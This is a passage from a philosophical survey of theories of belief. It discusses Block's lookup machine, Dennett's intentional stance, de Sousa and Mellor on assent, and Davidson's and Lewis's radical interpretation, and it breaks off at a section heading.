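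In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of this idea, a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation as sensibly as any person. Its programmers have listed every possible hour-long conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with that remark, picks one and types the next line. When the person answers, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Block said that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster. He was writing about intelligence, but it seems just as odd to say that the machine believes what it types. If so, a person and a machine can be disposed to say exactly the same things even though only the person believes any of them.

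Nobody could build this machine. Even if a person could type only 1,000 different remarks at each turn, there would be 1,000²⁷, or 10⁸¹, possible sequences of remarks after 27 turns, and the machine would have to store a reply for each one. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. In "The Turing Test as Interactive Proof" (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this kind of reasoning to argue that a long enough conversation can be good evidence of intelligence, because no machine that fits in the universe could get through it by looking up the answers.

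Block had expected this reply. He said that his machine only had to be possible in principle, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. It might even be physically possible, he said, since a machine could store an unlimited amount if matter were infinitely divisible. The size of the list matters a good deal to someone who wants to know whether the thing she is talking to has beliefs, because it lets her safely ignore the possibility of Block's machine, but much less to someone who wants to know what having beliefs consists in.

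Dennett's remarks in *True Believers* fit the first of these concerns better. He argued that his apparently shallow criterion severely restricts what a believer can be like inside. As engineers make a system more versatile, the number of cases it has to handle explodes, and the brain must have some efficient way of coping with them. But he also wrote that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to being a believer. Block's machine is as predictable from that stance as a person is, so the definition, taken literally, counts it as a believer.

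A defender of Dennett could say that the beliefs behind the conversation are those of the programmers, who worked out every reply in advance. The machine would then be like a letter, which can make sense without believing anything. The chess computer is different, because it finds moves that its programmers never thought of. This distinction is reasonable, but it means that whether a system has beliefs depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

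Christopher Peacocke, a British philosopher, described a related case in *Sense and Content* (1983). He imagined a human body with no working brain. A computer on Mars controls all the body's movements by radio, using a vast but finite list of what a typical person with a given history would do in each situation. From the outside, the body seems to be an ordinary human being, but Peacocke denied that it has beliefs.

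Dennett had already conceded something similar. Stich quotes him as saying that if some people turned out to be organic puppets controlled remotely by Martians, this would upset our views about whether they were believers and moral agents. Stich asks why it should, since we could still predict their behaviour just as well from the intentional stance. Stich concludes that our ordinary concept of belief is about inner states that cause behaviour.

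There is a better reply to Peacocke's case than to Block's. Interpreters must first decide what system they are interpreting, and the body is only part of it. If living Martians control the body, the beliefs are theirs, because the best predictions come from asking what the Martians want. The body will stop behaving like a person as soon as they get bored. If a computer controls the body, the two together might be a believer whose control centre is far from its limbs, though a computer that only looks up answers in a list raises Block's problem again.

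### Sentences in the head

Representationalists also have arguments for their own view. Jerry Fodor argued from the 1970s onwards that beliefs involve sentences in a language of thought, which the brain stores and manipulates somewhat as a computer does symbols. This would explain why someone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog, since both thoughts have the same parts in a different order. It would also explain how one thought leads to another that follows from it. If the brain works on the form of its sentences, it can go from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" to "the match is off", whatever the subject, while Block's machine has nothing that works this way.

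In *True Believers*, Dennett thought that some loose version of Fodor's hypothesis would probably prove correct, because nobody had come up with another way for a finite brain to handle an almost limitless variety of thoughts. But he denied that it had to be correct. The success of the intentional stance shows that there is a pattern in what people do, but the claim that a matching pattern of sentences in the brain produces it needs separate evidence.

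*Real Patterns* shows how a sharp pattern can arise from a blurred one. Dennett scattered dots so that they were densest around five lines and thinned out gradually between them. He then repeatedly took three neighbouring dots and changed them all to the majority colour. Black bars with fairly clear edges appeared, although nothing in the process specified where the edges should be. He suggested that beliefs may look so definite partly because people put them into words, and he used a separate term, "opinion", for the states that depend on being put into words.

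An example that Stich takes from him makes the same point. Jacques shoots Pierre in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests him on the spot, Tom reads about it in *The Times* and Boris in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, but they came to believe it in such different ways, and it means such different things to them, that they are unlikely to share a single inner state. Stich agrees that they don't, but he thinks it is enough if their states are similar in the ways that matter to whoever is describing them, and that these states may still cause what the men do. Representationalists can accept this too, so the example counts only against the view that people with the same belief must be in exactly the same state.

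Dennett argued that a belief can cause action even if it is only a pattern. His example was a sign saying "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning will affect the crowd more than changing the colour of its lettering. On Dennett's view, someone who finds that what people believe makes this kind of difference has already found a cause. Fodor could fairly ask what in the passers-by makes the difference, but the answer might be a different arrangement of neurons in each of them.

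More recent representationalists rely less on asking what else could explain our thoughts and more on experimental psychology. In "Against Dispositionalism" (2018), Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum proposed that beliefs are relations to structured inner representations, and that psychologists can find out what kind of relation by studying how people acquire, store and change beliefs. There is some evidence, for example, that people tend to accept what they hear before they assess it, and that they keep their beliefs in separate stores, so they can fail to put together two things they know. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argued mainly against Eric Schwitzgebel, who counts private feelings and thoughts as well as behaviour among the dispositions that make up a belief, but their argument also challenges Dennett. If the theory is right, psychologists can explain why an interpretation fails where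 it does, instead of dismissing the failure as noise. Dennett could accept these findings as discoveries made from the design stance. The findings would refute him only if equally predictable people whose brains worked differently would, for that reason, have no beliefs.

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, brings inner models into Dennett's own account. He suggests that people extract real patterns from their sensory input when they learn and update their internal models of the world, and he uses this to explain why common sense recognises the things it does. These models belong to the observer who finds a pattern, so they don't show that the person she is watching must contain anything similar. But observers have beliefs too. If an observer has an inner model of the world, a representationalist may say that her beliefs are in it,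 and Dennett would have to reply that the model can guide her without containing a separate item for each belief.

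## De Sousa, Dennett and Mellor on belief and assent, 1971 to 1978

Ramsey's theory can explain how far a woman with a credence of 0.6 in rain will go to avoid getting wet, but not what she is doing when she says flatly, to a neighbour or to herself, that it is going to rain. In "How to Give a Piece of Your Mind" (1971), the philosopher Ronald de Sousa answered by dividing belief into two levels, one that comes in degrees and one that doesn't. Dennett took his notion of opinion from this account.

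### Two levels of belief

According to Gozzano's *Rationality, Folk Psychology and the Belief-Opinion Distinction*, de Sousa held that human beings share the first level with infants and animals, and that Bayesian decision theory describes it. Gozzano illustrates this with a man who asks a woman to put her hand through a hole in his black box and promises that no scorpion will sting her. She hesitates because he may mean either that the box contains no scorpion or that it contains one that won't sting, and she has some credence in each possibility.

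Only language users reach the second level. De Sousa thought that people have a strong desire for truth, which he called epistemic lust, and that they don't treat truth as a matter of degree. So they also sort sentences into those they take to be true and the rest. Assenting to a sentence puts it among those taken to be true, or shows that it was already there. This collection resembles the stock of premisses that Price borrowed from Ramsey, but de Sousa added an account of how sentences enter it.

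Olsen (2014), in *Would You Believe That?*, uses an example to separate the levels. Someone sees a streak in the night and is 90% sure it was a cat. When she tells her friends the story, she calls the animal a cat. Then one of them, who may know that a civet has escaped from the zoo, asks whether she is certain. She has to weigh the alternatives and decide whether to commit herself, although she has learned nothing new about the animal.

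The two levels also explain how someone can reasonably say one thing and act as if she believed another. Suppose the woman with the box thinks there is a 5% chance of a sting. A sting would be 100 units bad for her, and the embarrassment of refusing would be 1 unit bad. Putting her hand in has an expected harm of 0.05 × 100 = 5 units, which is more than 1, so she refuses. But if someone asks her whether a scorpion would sting her, she may sincerely answer no. She isn't a hypocrite, because a wrong answer would harm her much less than a sting would.

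### Why animals have no specific beliefs

De Sousa claimed that animals and infants do not have specific beliefs. When we report a person's belief, we have to stay close to something she would say. If she assents to "the postman is at the door", we can't report her as believing that a father of three is at the door, even if the postman has three children. Olsen quotes de Sousa as saying that, with a dog, only our purposes in describing it limit our choice of words. We can say that it expects the postman, a stranger or something to bark at. De Sousa thought we have this freedom because there is no further fact about which sentence the dog believes, not because we have poor access to its mind. On his view, assent ties a belief to one sentence rather than another.

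Olsen finds the comparison a bit confused, because it sets a report of what a person has said against an estimate of what a dog believes. That is a fair complaint about the argument, but de Sousa's conclusion could still be right. The complaint does raise a difficulty for his first level, because if the dog's credence is 0.8, we need to say what it is 80% confident of. The best answer is probably that the dog distinguishes some possibilities and not others. It may tell the postman from its owner by smell, and have a credence in each arriving, without representing either of them in words.

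Language can also make people more specific than they were before they spoke. Dennett had noticed that ordering a meal may commit a customer to details she never had reason to want. Olsen extends this to belief with the example of someone who tells the time from the sun. His sense of the hour, which comes from shadows, the season and long practice, is vague. But if a friend asks him the time, he has to answer in hours and minutes. He says "twenty past four", although nothing in his experience favours that over a quarter past.

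### Assent as a bet on truth

De Sousa compared assenting to a sentence with betting that it is true. A simple formula can illustrate the comparison. Let $t$ be the value to someone of accepting a truth, $e$ the cost to her of accepting an error, and $c$ her credence in the sentence. If she gets nothing by withholding assent, assenting is worthwhile when

$$ct - (1-c)e > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c > \frac{e}{t+e}.$$

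If she minds an error as much as she values a truth, she will assent to whatever she thinks more likely than not. If she minds an error four times as much as she values a truth, she will assent only when her credence passes 0.8. If she instead values a truth four times as much as she minds an error ($t = 4$, $e = 1$), the threshold drops to 0.2. She may then assent to a sentence with a credence of 0.3, because the bet is worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. Gozzano credits de Sousa's theory with explaining why people sometimes believe what they otherwise think unlikely, and this is one way it could happen.

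In this simple form, though, the formula absurdly implies that she should sometimes assent to both a sentence and its negation. If her credence in a sentence is 0.3, her credence in its negation is 0.7, and both are above 0.2. Assenting to both would give her one truth and one error, for a guaranteed gain of 4 − 1 = 3, which is more than the expected value of either assent alone. But someone who wants to know whether it will rain doesn't want to accept both answers. If she may accept only one and they have the same stakes, she will choose the more likely one, and will never assent to what she thinks unlikely.

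The theory can avoid this if some truths are worth more than others. Suppose a detective has a credence of 0.4 that the butler did it, and spreads the rest over five other suspects. "The butler did it" would solve the case, so assenting to it is worth 4 to her if it is true. "The butler didn't do it" rules out only one suspect, so assenting to it is worth 1 if it is true. Assenting to either answer if it is false is worth −1. The expected value of assenting is then 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 for the first answer and 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 for the second. She therefore has reason to assent to the less likely answer.

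The philosopher Isaac Levi had built a theory of acceptance around this kind of trade-off in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). On his view, we want to accept a comprehensive account and also to avoid error, and these aims conflict because a more comprehensive account has more ways to be false. Bas van Fraassen used the same fact to argue that the features that make a powerful theory attractive also make it less probable, and so less worthy of belief. If he is right, the detective has good reason to investigate the butler first, but not to believe that the butler did it.

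### Description, norm and the lottery

De Sousa also argued that the theory describing what people believe will coincide with the theory of what it is rational for them to believe. At the first level, this is because we ascribe credences, as Ramsey did, by assuming that people choose rationally, so the credences we ascribe will obey the laws of probability. Mistakes must then occur elsewhere, and de Sousa placed them at the level of assent. He wrote that if you ascribe inconsistent beliefs to him, you must suppose that he has made mistakes in handling the sentences he accepts.

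This division explains some of the evidence against Bayesian decision theory better than it explains the rest. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects gave their estimates about Africa in words, so a follower of de Sousa could say that the wheel affected what they assented to but not their credences. Ellsberg's urn is harder to explain this way, because people's choices among the four bets fit no single set of credences, even if nobody asks them to say anything about the balls.

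The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961, is a problem for the second level itself. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. A woman's credence that any particular ticket will lose is 0.999. With a threshold of 0.2, 0.8 or even 0.99, she should assent to "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on up to ticket 1,000, and also to "one of these tickets will win". These 1,001 sentences cannot all be true.

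Her assents conflict, but her credences are consistent, since they imply that the expected number of losing tickets is 999, which is the actual number. She could avoid the conflict by assenting only when her credence is above 0.999. But she would then have to think an error more than 999 times as bad as a truth is good, and the same conflict would arise in a lottery with 10,000 tickets.

She also hasn't made a mistake in handling her sentences, so de Sousa's explanation of inconsistency doesn't apply to her. With $t = 4$ and $e = 1$, she knows in advance that she will accept 1,000 truths and one error, for a total of 4,000 − 1 = 3,999. Withdrawing any one assent would lower her expected total. A person who wanted as many truths as possible without too many errors would knowingly accept an inconsistent set.

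One response is to allow someone to assent to each of several sentences without assenting to their conjunction. A historian, for example, may be 99% confident of each of the 100 claims in her book and still write in the preface that the book probably contains a mistake. If the claims are independent, her credence that they are all true should be only about 0.37. The preface seems honest and sensible, and nobody would ask her to withdraw either the preface or the claims.

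Another response is to treat everything she accepts as a single bet. An inconsistent set is then certain to lose, so she will never accept one. But she could accept, with credence 0.9, that tickets 1 to 100 will all lose, and she would have no reason to choose those 100 over any others. The first response seems better for the preface, and the second for a detective's account of a murder, where one false claim can ruin the whole account. De Sousa's comparison with betting does not by itself settle whether to place one bet or many.

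### What assent is for

Mark Kaplan, an American philosopher and a Bayesian, says in *Confessions of a Modest Bayesian* (1993) that de Sousa's paper inspired his own account of acceptance, first published in 1981. On that account, someone accepts a proposition if she would defend it were her aim to defend the truth, even if she isn't certain of it. Bayesians challenge anyone who thinks people have outright beliefs to explain what difference it makes whether a rational person also accepts something, if her credences and utilities already determine what she does. Kaplan's account let him reply that acceptance describes a different practice, in which people assert things and argue for them, as he was doing in his paper.

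The clause about her aim matters because speaking is also an action with consequences. An engineer who is 98% sure that a bridge is safe may refuse to say so to the driver of a loaded lorry, because he could die if she is wrong. She might defend the same claim without hesitation in a seminar. Under Kaplan's definition, she accepts that the bridge is safe in both cases, because acceptance depends on what she would say if only truth were at stake.

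Lance (1995), in *Subjective Probability and Acceptance*, argued that Kaplan had conceded too much to the Bayesians, because decision theory can't get started without acceptance. He imagined someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake:

| | Thick ice | Thin ice |
|---|---|---|
| She skates | 5 | −20 |
| She doesn't skate | −1 | −1 |

On these figures she should skate as long as her credence in thin ice is below 0.24. But the utility of 5 for skating on thick ice is right only if there isn't a sniper in the woods waiting to shoot anyone who doesn't fall through. She could add a column for the sniper, but then the utilities would depend on whether his gun was loaded, and so on without end. Lance concluded that the calculation always depends on something that the skater either accepts or gives a credence of 1. He preferred to say that she accepts it, by which he meant that she is committed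 to defending it against legitimate challenges.

His argument is strong if the skater is doing the sum herself, since she can't list every possibility, but weaker if an observer is describing her. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, the value of skating on thick ice is an average over all the ways it could turn out, including the remote chance of a sniper. An observer could infer this average from her preferences, using Ramsey's approach, even if neither of them had thought about snipers. So acceptance may be necessary for deliberating about a choice but not for having preferences that fit the theory.

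### Dennett on changing one's mind

Dennett took up de Sousa's distinction in "How to Change Your Mind", an essay in his book *Brainstorms* (1978). Olsen reports that Dennett found that de Sousa had a name for the act of assenting but none for the state it leaves behind. Dennett called this state an opinion and kept "belief" for the states that we ascribe from the intentional stance, so on his usage a dog has beliefs but no opinions.

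Dennett used opinions to explain what happens when someone changes her mind. Suppose a manager starts the month with a credence of 0.7 that a new employee is honest. Small things bother her, and by the end of the month her credence has fallen to 0.4. Her beliefs have been changing all month, but she may not have noticed. She changes her mind when she says to herself, "No, I was wrong about him." A dog that gives up waiting at the window has also come to expect something different, but on Dennett's account it hasn't changed its mind, because it had never made up its mind.

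Dennett didn't think that we make up our minds by calculation. Olsen quotes him as saying that we look at the pros and cons "and leap". This fits de Sousa's theory less neatly than Dennett's debt to him might suggest, because a bet with known stakes and a known credence has a right answer that can be calculated. But the manager has no exact figure for her credence, and still less for how bad an error would be for her, so she can't use the formula to decide, even if it is right about when she ought to assent.

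Annette Baier gave a rival account, summarised in the abstract of *Mind and change of mind* (1979). She held that a creature that can change its mind must be able to follow rules, judge when they apply, and respond to training and criticism. These abilities require conventions but not language, which is necessary only for the further ability to criticise criticism itself. Baier's condition fits a trained sheepdog that starts to drive the flock the wrong way and turns back when the shepherd whistles. Dennett could allow that the dog has corrected itself but insist that only the manager has revised a verdict, which requires sentences.

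### Self-deception and weakness of will

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* describes a traditional model in which deceiving oneself is like deceiving someone else. On this model, a self-deceiver knows the truth and intentionally gets himself to believe the opposite, so he seems to hold two contradictory beliefs at once. It is hard to see how anyone could do that, or how an interpreter who assumes people are rational could ascribe both beliefs.

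If credence and assent belong to separate levels, they can conflict without creating a contradiction within either level. A father may have a very low credence that his son will stop gambling, and so keep his wallet locked away, while assenting to "he'll stop soon". Gozzano reports that Dennett used this kind of gap between belief and opinion to defend the assumption of rationality. The father's beliefs are still the ones he ought to have, given what he has seen, and the fault lies in the connection between his beliefs and his opinions.

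But a bet on truth doesn't explain why the father assents. The detective had a reason to bet on the butler because she wanted a true answer, but the father wants comfort, and "he'll stop soon" comforts him whether or not it is true. The theory has to allow bets aimed at things other than truth, and assent then loses its special connection with the desire for truth.

One of Gozzano's examples is a worse fit. A man buys a single lottery ticket, assumes that he will win, and offers the ticket as collateral for a new car. If his opinion and his belief differ, the opinion is that he will win and the belief is that he almost certainly won't. But belief is supposed to guide action, and offering the ticket fits the opinion. He may just be seeing whether the dealer will accept it, in which case his action fits his belief after all. If he signed a loan that would ruin him unless he won, we would have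 good evidence that his credence in winning was far too high, and that the fault was already present at the first level.

Gozzano's other example is a woman who argues that smoking is dangerous while lighting a cigarette. Her case need not involve a gap of any kind, since she may be 95% confident that smoking will harm her and still want the cigarette. It becomes puzzling only if she also judges that, all things considered, she would do better not to smoke. Philosophers call acting against such a judgement akrasia, or weakness of will. Akrasia could be described as a gap, in which she has assented to a verdict that doesn't match the credences and desires that move her, but this doesn't explain why the verdict has so little influence on what she does.

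Donald Davidson instead supposed that boundaries between parts of the mind keep contradictory beliefs apart. Gozzano objects to both proposals because people cope with smokers and hopeful gamblers every day without any theory of boundaries or levels. If such a theory were necessary, ordinary psychology could not explain behaviour that it seems to explain quite well. He suggests that we relax our idea of rationality instead of dividing the mind.

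On his view, we judge whether an action makes sense by one of three standards: what the person ought to do given her goals, what we would do in her place, or what people usually do. If a traveller's guides in the Amazon suddenly start climbing trees, he does well to climb one too, before he knows the reason. By the third standard the smoker is not akratic, because people do smoke when they are nervous or used to it, whatever they say about the dangers. Gozzano thinks we should choose between the standards by a principle of charity, applying the one that makes best sense of what the person did.

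He is right that we often predict weak-willed people from experience, as Stich predicted mistakes in arithmetic. But his proposal has the same drawback as letting an interpreter redescribe the outcomes of a choice until it looks consistent. If we always choose the standard most lenient to the smoker, we will hardly ever find anyone weak-willed. The smoker herself may disagree and say that she is being an idiot, and the fact that other people smoke when nervous gives her no reason to take it back.

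### Mellor on conscious belief

In "Conscious Belief" (1978), the Cambridge philosopher D. H. Mellor tried to explain assent without a second kind of belief. He accepted Ramsey's view that beliefs are dispositions to act, and that we can have them without being conscious of them. He argued that assenting to a proposition is believing that one believes it. The woman with the umbrella believes that it will rain, which is a fact about how she is disposed to act. She assents to it if she also has a belief of the same kind about herself, namely that she believes it will rain.

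Mellor thought that speech depends on assent in this sense. Someone who speaks sincerely wants to say what she believes, and to do this on purpose she needs a belief about what she believes. Her belief that it will rain, together with her desire to stay dry, is enough to make her reach for an umbrella. But it isn't enough to make her tell a neighbour truthfully what she believes, just as having money in the bank isn't enough to make her tell him truthfully how much she has. Mellor's view also explains how a sincere speaker can be wrong about herself, since she is sincere if she says what she believes she believes, even if she doesn't believe it.

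But people often speak without wanting to report their beliefs. A small child who shouts "It's snowing!" may just want her mother to know. To choose those words, she needs to believe that it is snowing and that shouting will let her mother know. It isn't obvious that she needs any belief about her own beliefs, and children say such things before they show much understanding of what a belief is. De Sousa's account requires less of her, because she only has to take the sentence to be true.

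Mellor's theory works best for cases like his jealous husband. In one version, a man searches his wife's pockets and follows her to work, but sincerely insists that she is faithful. On Mellor's theory, he believes that she is unfaithful, since he is disposed to act as if she were. He also believes that he believes she is faithful. This second belief is false, but it doesn't contradict the first, because it is about him and not his wife. De Sousa and Dennett would say that the husband has an opinion that doesn't match his beliefs. Mellor can say that he is mistaken about what he believes, which requires only one kind of belief.

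The two accounts differ in what we should expect of the husband. If he believes that he has a trusting man's beliefs, and understands that beliefs show in action, he should expect to act like a trusting man and be surprised to find his hand in her coat pocket. But suppose he says, "I know she's faithful, and I know I'll be going through her pockets again tonight." He predicts his own behaviour correctly and still seems to assent to her fidelity. Mellor could reply that the husband doesn't connect his searching with what he believes, or that he doesn't really assent, whereas de Sousa can accept what he says.

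Degrees of belief also raise a problem for Mellor's account. Suppose a woman's credence in rain is 0.6 and she knows it. Mellor holds that she assents if she believes that she believes it will rain, but this leaves open whether a credence of 0.6 counts as believing it. De Sousa's view of assent as a bet could at least explain why she might assent at 0.6 on one occasion and hold back on another.

A more basic objection is that Mellor's account leaves out consciousness. A woman who is fast asleep may believe that she believes Paris is the capital of France, since this second belief is also a disposition, but she isn't conscious of anything. Mellor would have to require that the second belief be active at the time. He would then need to explain what makes a belief active. If the explanation were a third belief about the second, he would need a fourth to make the third active.

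Even an active belief about one's beliefs might not be enough for assent. Suppose a therapist shows the jealous husband a list of his searches, and he concludes that he must believe his wife is unfaithful. Now he believes that he believes it, and has it clearly in mind. Yet he may say, "Apparently I believe she's unfaithful, but she isn't." He has learned something about himself as he might learn it about a stranger, and he still doesn't assent. A defender of Mellor could exclude this case by requiring that the husband's second belief come directly from the first, through an inner sense, and not from evidence about what he has done. But we can still imagine an inner sense that gave him reliable knowledge of what he believed without making it seem true to him that his wife was unfaithful. L. Jonathan Cohen would treat this seeming true as the essential part of believing.

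## Speakers, animals and infants, from 1973

De Sousa, Dennett and Mellor could assume that an observer understands the sentences people assent to. Donald Davidson, who had worked on the Stanford experiments on choice in the 1950s, asked how anyone comes to understand them. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973) he imagined an interpreter among people whose language nobody has translated. The interpreter can see what is going on around the speakers and, Davidson supposed, can tell when they hold a sentence to be true. From this the interpreter has to work out both what they mean and what they believe.

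### Beliefs and meanings together

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, gives the example of someone who says "That's a cow" while looking at a bull. She may have mistaken the bull for a cow, or she may know it is a bull and use "cow" for both sexes. An interpreter who knew either what she meant or what she believed could work out the other, but he knows neither. People hold a sentence true because of what they believe and what they mean by it, just as they take an umbrella because of what they believe and what they want.

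An interpreter can't find out a speaker's beliefs before interpreting her words. Olsen quotes Davidson's remark that it would be absurd to try to learn, without asking, whether someone believes there is a largest prime number. She objects that nobody has to ask, because anyone who understands primes knows there is no largest one, and we can be certain that the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss didn't believe in one. But we know from Gauss's writing that he understood primes, so language is still part of the evidence.

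Davidson's solution was to hold belief constant while working out meaning. The interpreter assumes that the speakers are mostly right about what is in front of them and mostly consistent. If they hold "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby, and rarely at other times, he supposes that the sentence is true if and only if it is raining. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* labels its two parts coherence, which is agreement with the interpreter's logic, and correspondence, which is agreement with the world as he sees it.

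A language has infinitely many sentences, so the interpreter can't learn their meanings one at a time. Davidson proposed that the interpreter build a theory of a kind that the logician Alfred Tarski invented. Its finite list of rules for words and ways of combining them implies the condition under which each sentence is true.

Charity lets the interpreter disagree with the speaker about some things. Davidson thought agreement about general laws usually matters more than agreement about particular cases, and agreement about what anyone can see matters more than agreement about what is hidden. For the bull, he suggested looking at a related sentence, such as "That's an udder". If the speaker takes back "That's a cow" on noticing that the animal has no udder, she probably made a mistake. If she sees no connection, she probably uses "cow" more widely than the interpreter.

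In "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973), the philosopher Richard Grandy argued that charity, which tries to make a speaker right as often as possible, may credit her with truths she had no way of knowing. If she sees a straight stick half under water for the first time and assents to a sentence about its shape, the sentence is more likely to mean that the stick is bent than that it is straight. Grandy proposed that interpreters should instead assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected with each other and with the world in much the same way as their own. Davidson could accept most of this, since he held that mistakes have particular explanations, such as the bending of light.

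### Which sentences would she rather have true?

Davidson saw that an interpreter needs to know more than which sentences a speaker holds true. To understand sentences about things that are harder to observe, the interpreter must also know which sentences the speaker counts as evidence for which others, and so how changes in her confidence in one affect her confidence in another. This requires knowing her credences, or degrees of belief. Ramsey had shown how to find credences from choices, but his experimenter describes the options in words and assumes that the subject understands them the same way.

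In "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980), Davidson tried to work out a speaker's credences, utilities and meanings all at once from her preferences for one sentence being true rather than another. The interpreter knows which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true, but doesn't yet know what either means.

He borrowed the mathematics from Richard Jeffrey, whose version of decision theory does without bets. Jeffrey gave every proposition both a credence and a desirability, which is how welcome its truth would be to the agent. Davidson applied the idea to sentences. If $s$ and $t$ can't both be true, then

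$$\text{des}(s \text{ or } t) = \frac{\text{prob}(s)\,\text{des}(s) + \text{prob}(t)\,\text{des}(t)}{\text{prob}(s)+\text{prob}(t)}.$$

Now let $t$ be "not $s$". The sentence "$s$ or not $s$" is a logical truth, and it is no news to anyone, so Jeffrey gave it a desirability of 0. The formula becomes

$$\text{prob}(s)\,\text{des}(s) + \big(1-\text{prob}(s)\big)\,\text{des}(\text{not } s) = 0,$$

from which it follows that

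$$\text{prob}(s) = \frac{1}{1 - \text{des}(s)/\text{des}(\text{not } s)}.$$

If rain has a desirability of −4 for a woman and no rain has a desirability of 6, her credence in rain is 1/(1 + 4/6) = 0.6. The equation also implies that a sentence and its negation can't both be better or both be worse than a logical truth, so if rain would be bad news, its absence can't be bad news too.

The interpreter can't apply any of this until he knows which of the speaker's words mean "or" and "not". So Davidson's first step was to look for "not both", which logicians call the Sheffer stroke and from which they can define "and", "or", "not" and "if". Suppose the speaker joins pairs of sentences with a word that the interpreter doesn't know, written here as |. If it means "not both", then $s|s$ means "not $s$". And if $a$ is short for $t|u$, then $a|(a|a)$ means "not both $a$ and not $a$", which is a logical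 truth. Her preferences should then follow two rules, whatever $s$, $t$ and $u$ are:

- If she prefers $s$ to $a|(a|a)$, she doesn't prefer $s|s$ to $a|(a|a)$.
- If she prefers $a|(a|a)$ to $s$, she doesn't prefer $a|(a|a)$ to $s|s$.

If the word means "and", it fails the first rule. $s|s$ is then just $s$, and $a|(a|a)$ is just $a$, so by that rule, if she prefers $s$ to $a$, she doesn't prefer $s$ to $a$. A word meaning "if" passes, but only because "if $s$ then $s$" is a logical truth. She would then be indifferent between $s|s$ and $t|t$ for every pair of sentences, so Davidson added the condition that she prefers one to the other for at least one pair. He held that this leaves "not both" as the only possible meaning.

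Now that the interpreter can recognise negations, he or she can compare credences. Suppose the speaker would be equally glad of two pieces of good news, but would mind less if the first turned out to be false than if the second did. By Jeffrey's equation, she thinks the first less likely. This makes sense, because people lose little when they learn that they haven't got something they never expected. With enough such comparisons, the interpreter can build scales for both credence and desirability.

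The interpreter finds out what the speaker is talking about only at this stage. If her credence in a sentence is high whenever the coffee is ready and low when it isn't, he provisionally takes the sentence to mean that the coffee is ready. For words further from observation, he looks at what raises and lowers her credence in sentences containing them.

Jeffrey's method does not fix credences as firmly as the example suggests. If we multiply the woman's credence in each sentence by 1 + 0.05*d*, where *d* is its desirability, and divide the desirability by the same number, the new figures still fit all her preferences, as long as nothing has a desirability as low as −20. Her credence in rain drops from 0.6 to 0.48, and the desirabilities of rain and no rain become −5 and about 4.6. Davidson welcomed this looseness because he expected interpreters to have similar freedom in assigning meanings.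 But, as with the rescaling that Savage's theorem allows, credences of 0.6 and 0.48 are different opinions about rain.

It is also hard to see how the interpreter could discover which of two sentences someone wants to be true when he doesn't know what either means. Davidson admitted that this preference is a complicated psychological state, but he thought an interpreter could recognise a bad method of detecting it by the nonsense it produced. He wanted to show that belief, desire and meaning are connected closely enough for an interpreter to find all three from one kind of evidence, and said he was not describing how people actually learn to understand one another. *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* argues that even the earlier project could not succeed, because the interpreter's data are too limited for his goal.

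### Lewis and Karl

David Lewis's *Radical interpretation* (1974) began as a response to Davidson, according to Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality*. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would do in other circumstances. From these facts, we have to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words.

Lewis laid down six constraints on the answer:

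- Charity: Karl believes and wants roughly what he ought to, given the life he has had.
- Rationalisation: his beliefs and desires make sense of his behaviour. If his arm goes up, they should make raising it a good idea.
- Truthfulness: the meanings we give his sentences make him generally truthful.
- Generativity: those meanings follow from reasonably simple rules.
- Manifestation: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
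- Triangle: his beliefs and desires come out the same whether we state them in our language or in his.

Lewis's charity concerns what is reasonable on Karl's evidence, so the straight stick in the water causes no difficulty. His preferred method also differs from Davidson's in its order, first using Karl's behaviour and history to find his beliefs and desires, then using those to find the meanings of his words. The first stage doesn't require Karl to speak, so we could apply it to a dog. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis said he had stated the problem too individualistically, by asking about Karl without considering others of his kind.

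### Malcolm's dog

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, so it puts its paws on the trunk of the oak and barks up into the branches. Malcolm thought that anyone watching would say, rightly, that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Davidson disagreed in "Rational Animals" (1982). Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight and the one the cat climbed last time. A person could believe that the cat was in this tree without believing it was in the oldest one, but Davidson could make no sense of asking whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. De Sousa had reached a similar conclusion about animals by comparing them with people who assent to sentences.

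Davidson argued that even if the dog can have a belief about that tree without thinking of it as the oldest or as an oak, it must still think of the tree as something. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs, for instance that trees grow, need water and burn. No single one of these is essential, but without many of them there is no reason to call the belief a belief about a tree. He held that in listing such beliefs we soon reach some that we have no idea how to look for in a dog.

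This argument works better against one description of the dog's belief than against the dog having beliefs at all. The dog may sort things by whether they can hide a cat, and have many expectations about those that can, such as that they stay where they are and that cats come down from them. Davidson said only that these considerations suggest there can't be much thought without language.

Davidson knew that people successfully predict what dogs will do by ascribing beliefs to them, and that they have no better method. But someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might predict what one will do by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane, and would be wrong about the desire. Davidson's better explanation was that people with that desire built the missile. He acknowledged that animals behave much more like us than missiles do, and that we often have no better explanation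 of what animals do.

### The argument from surprise

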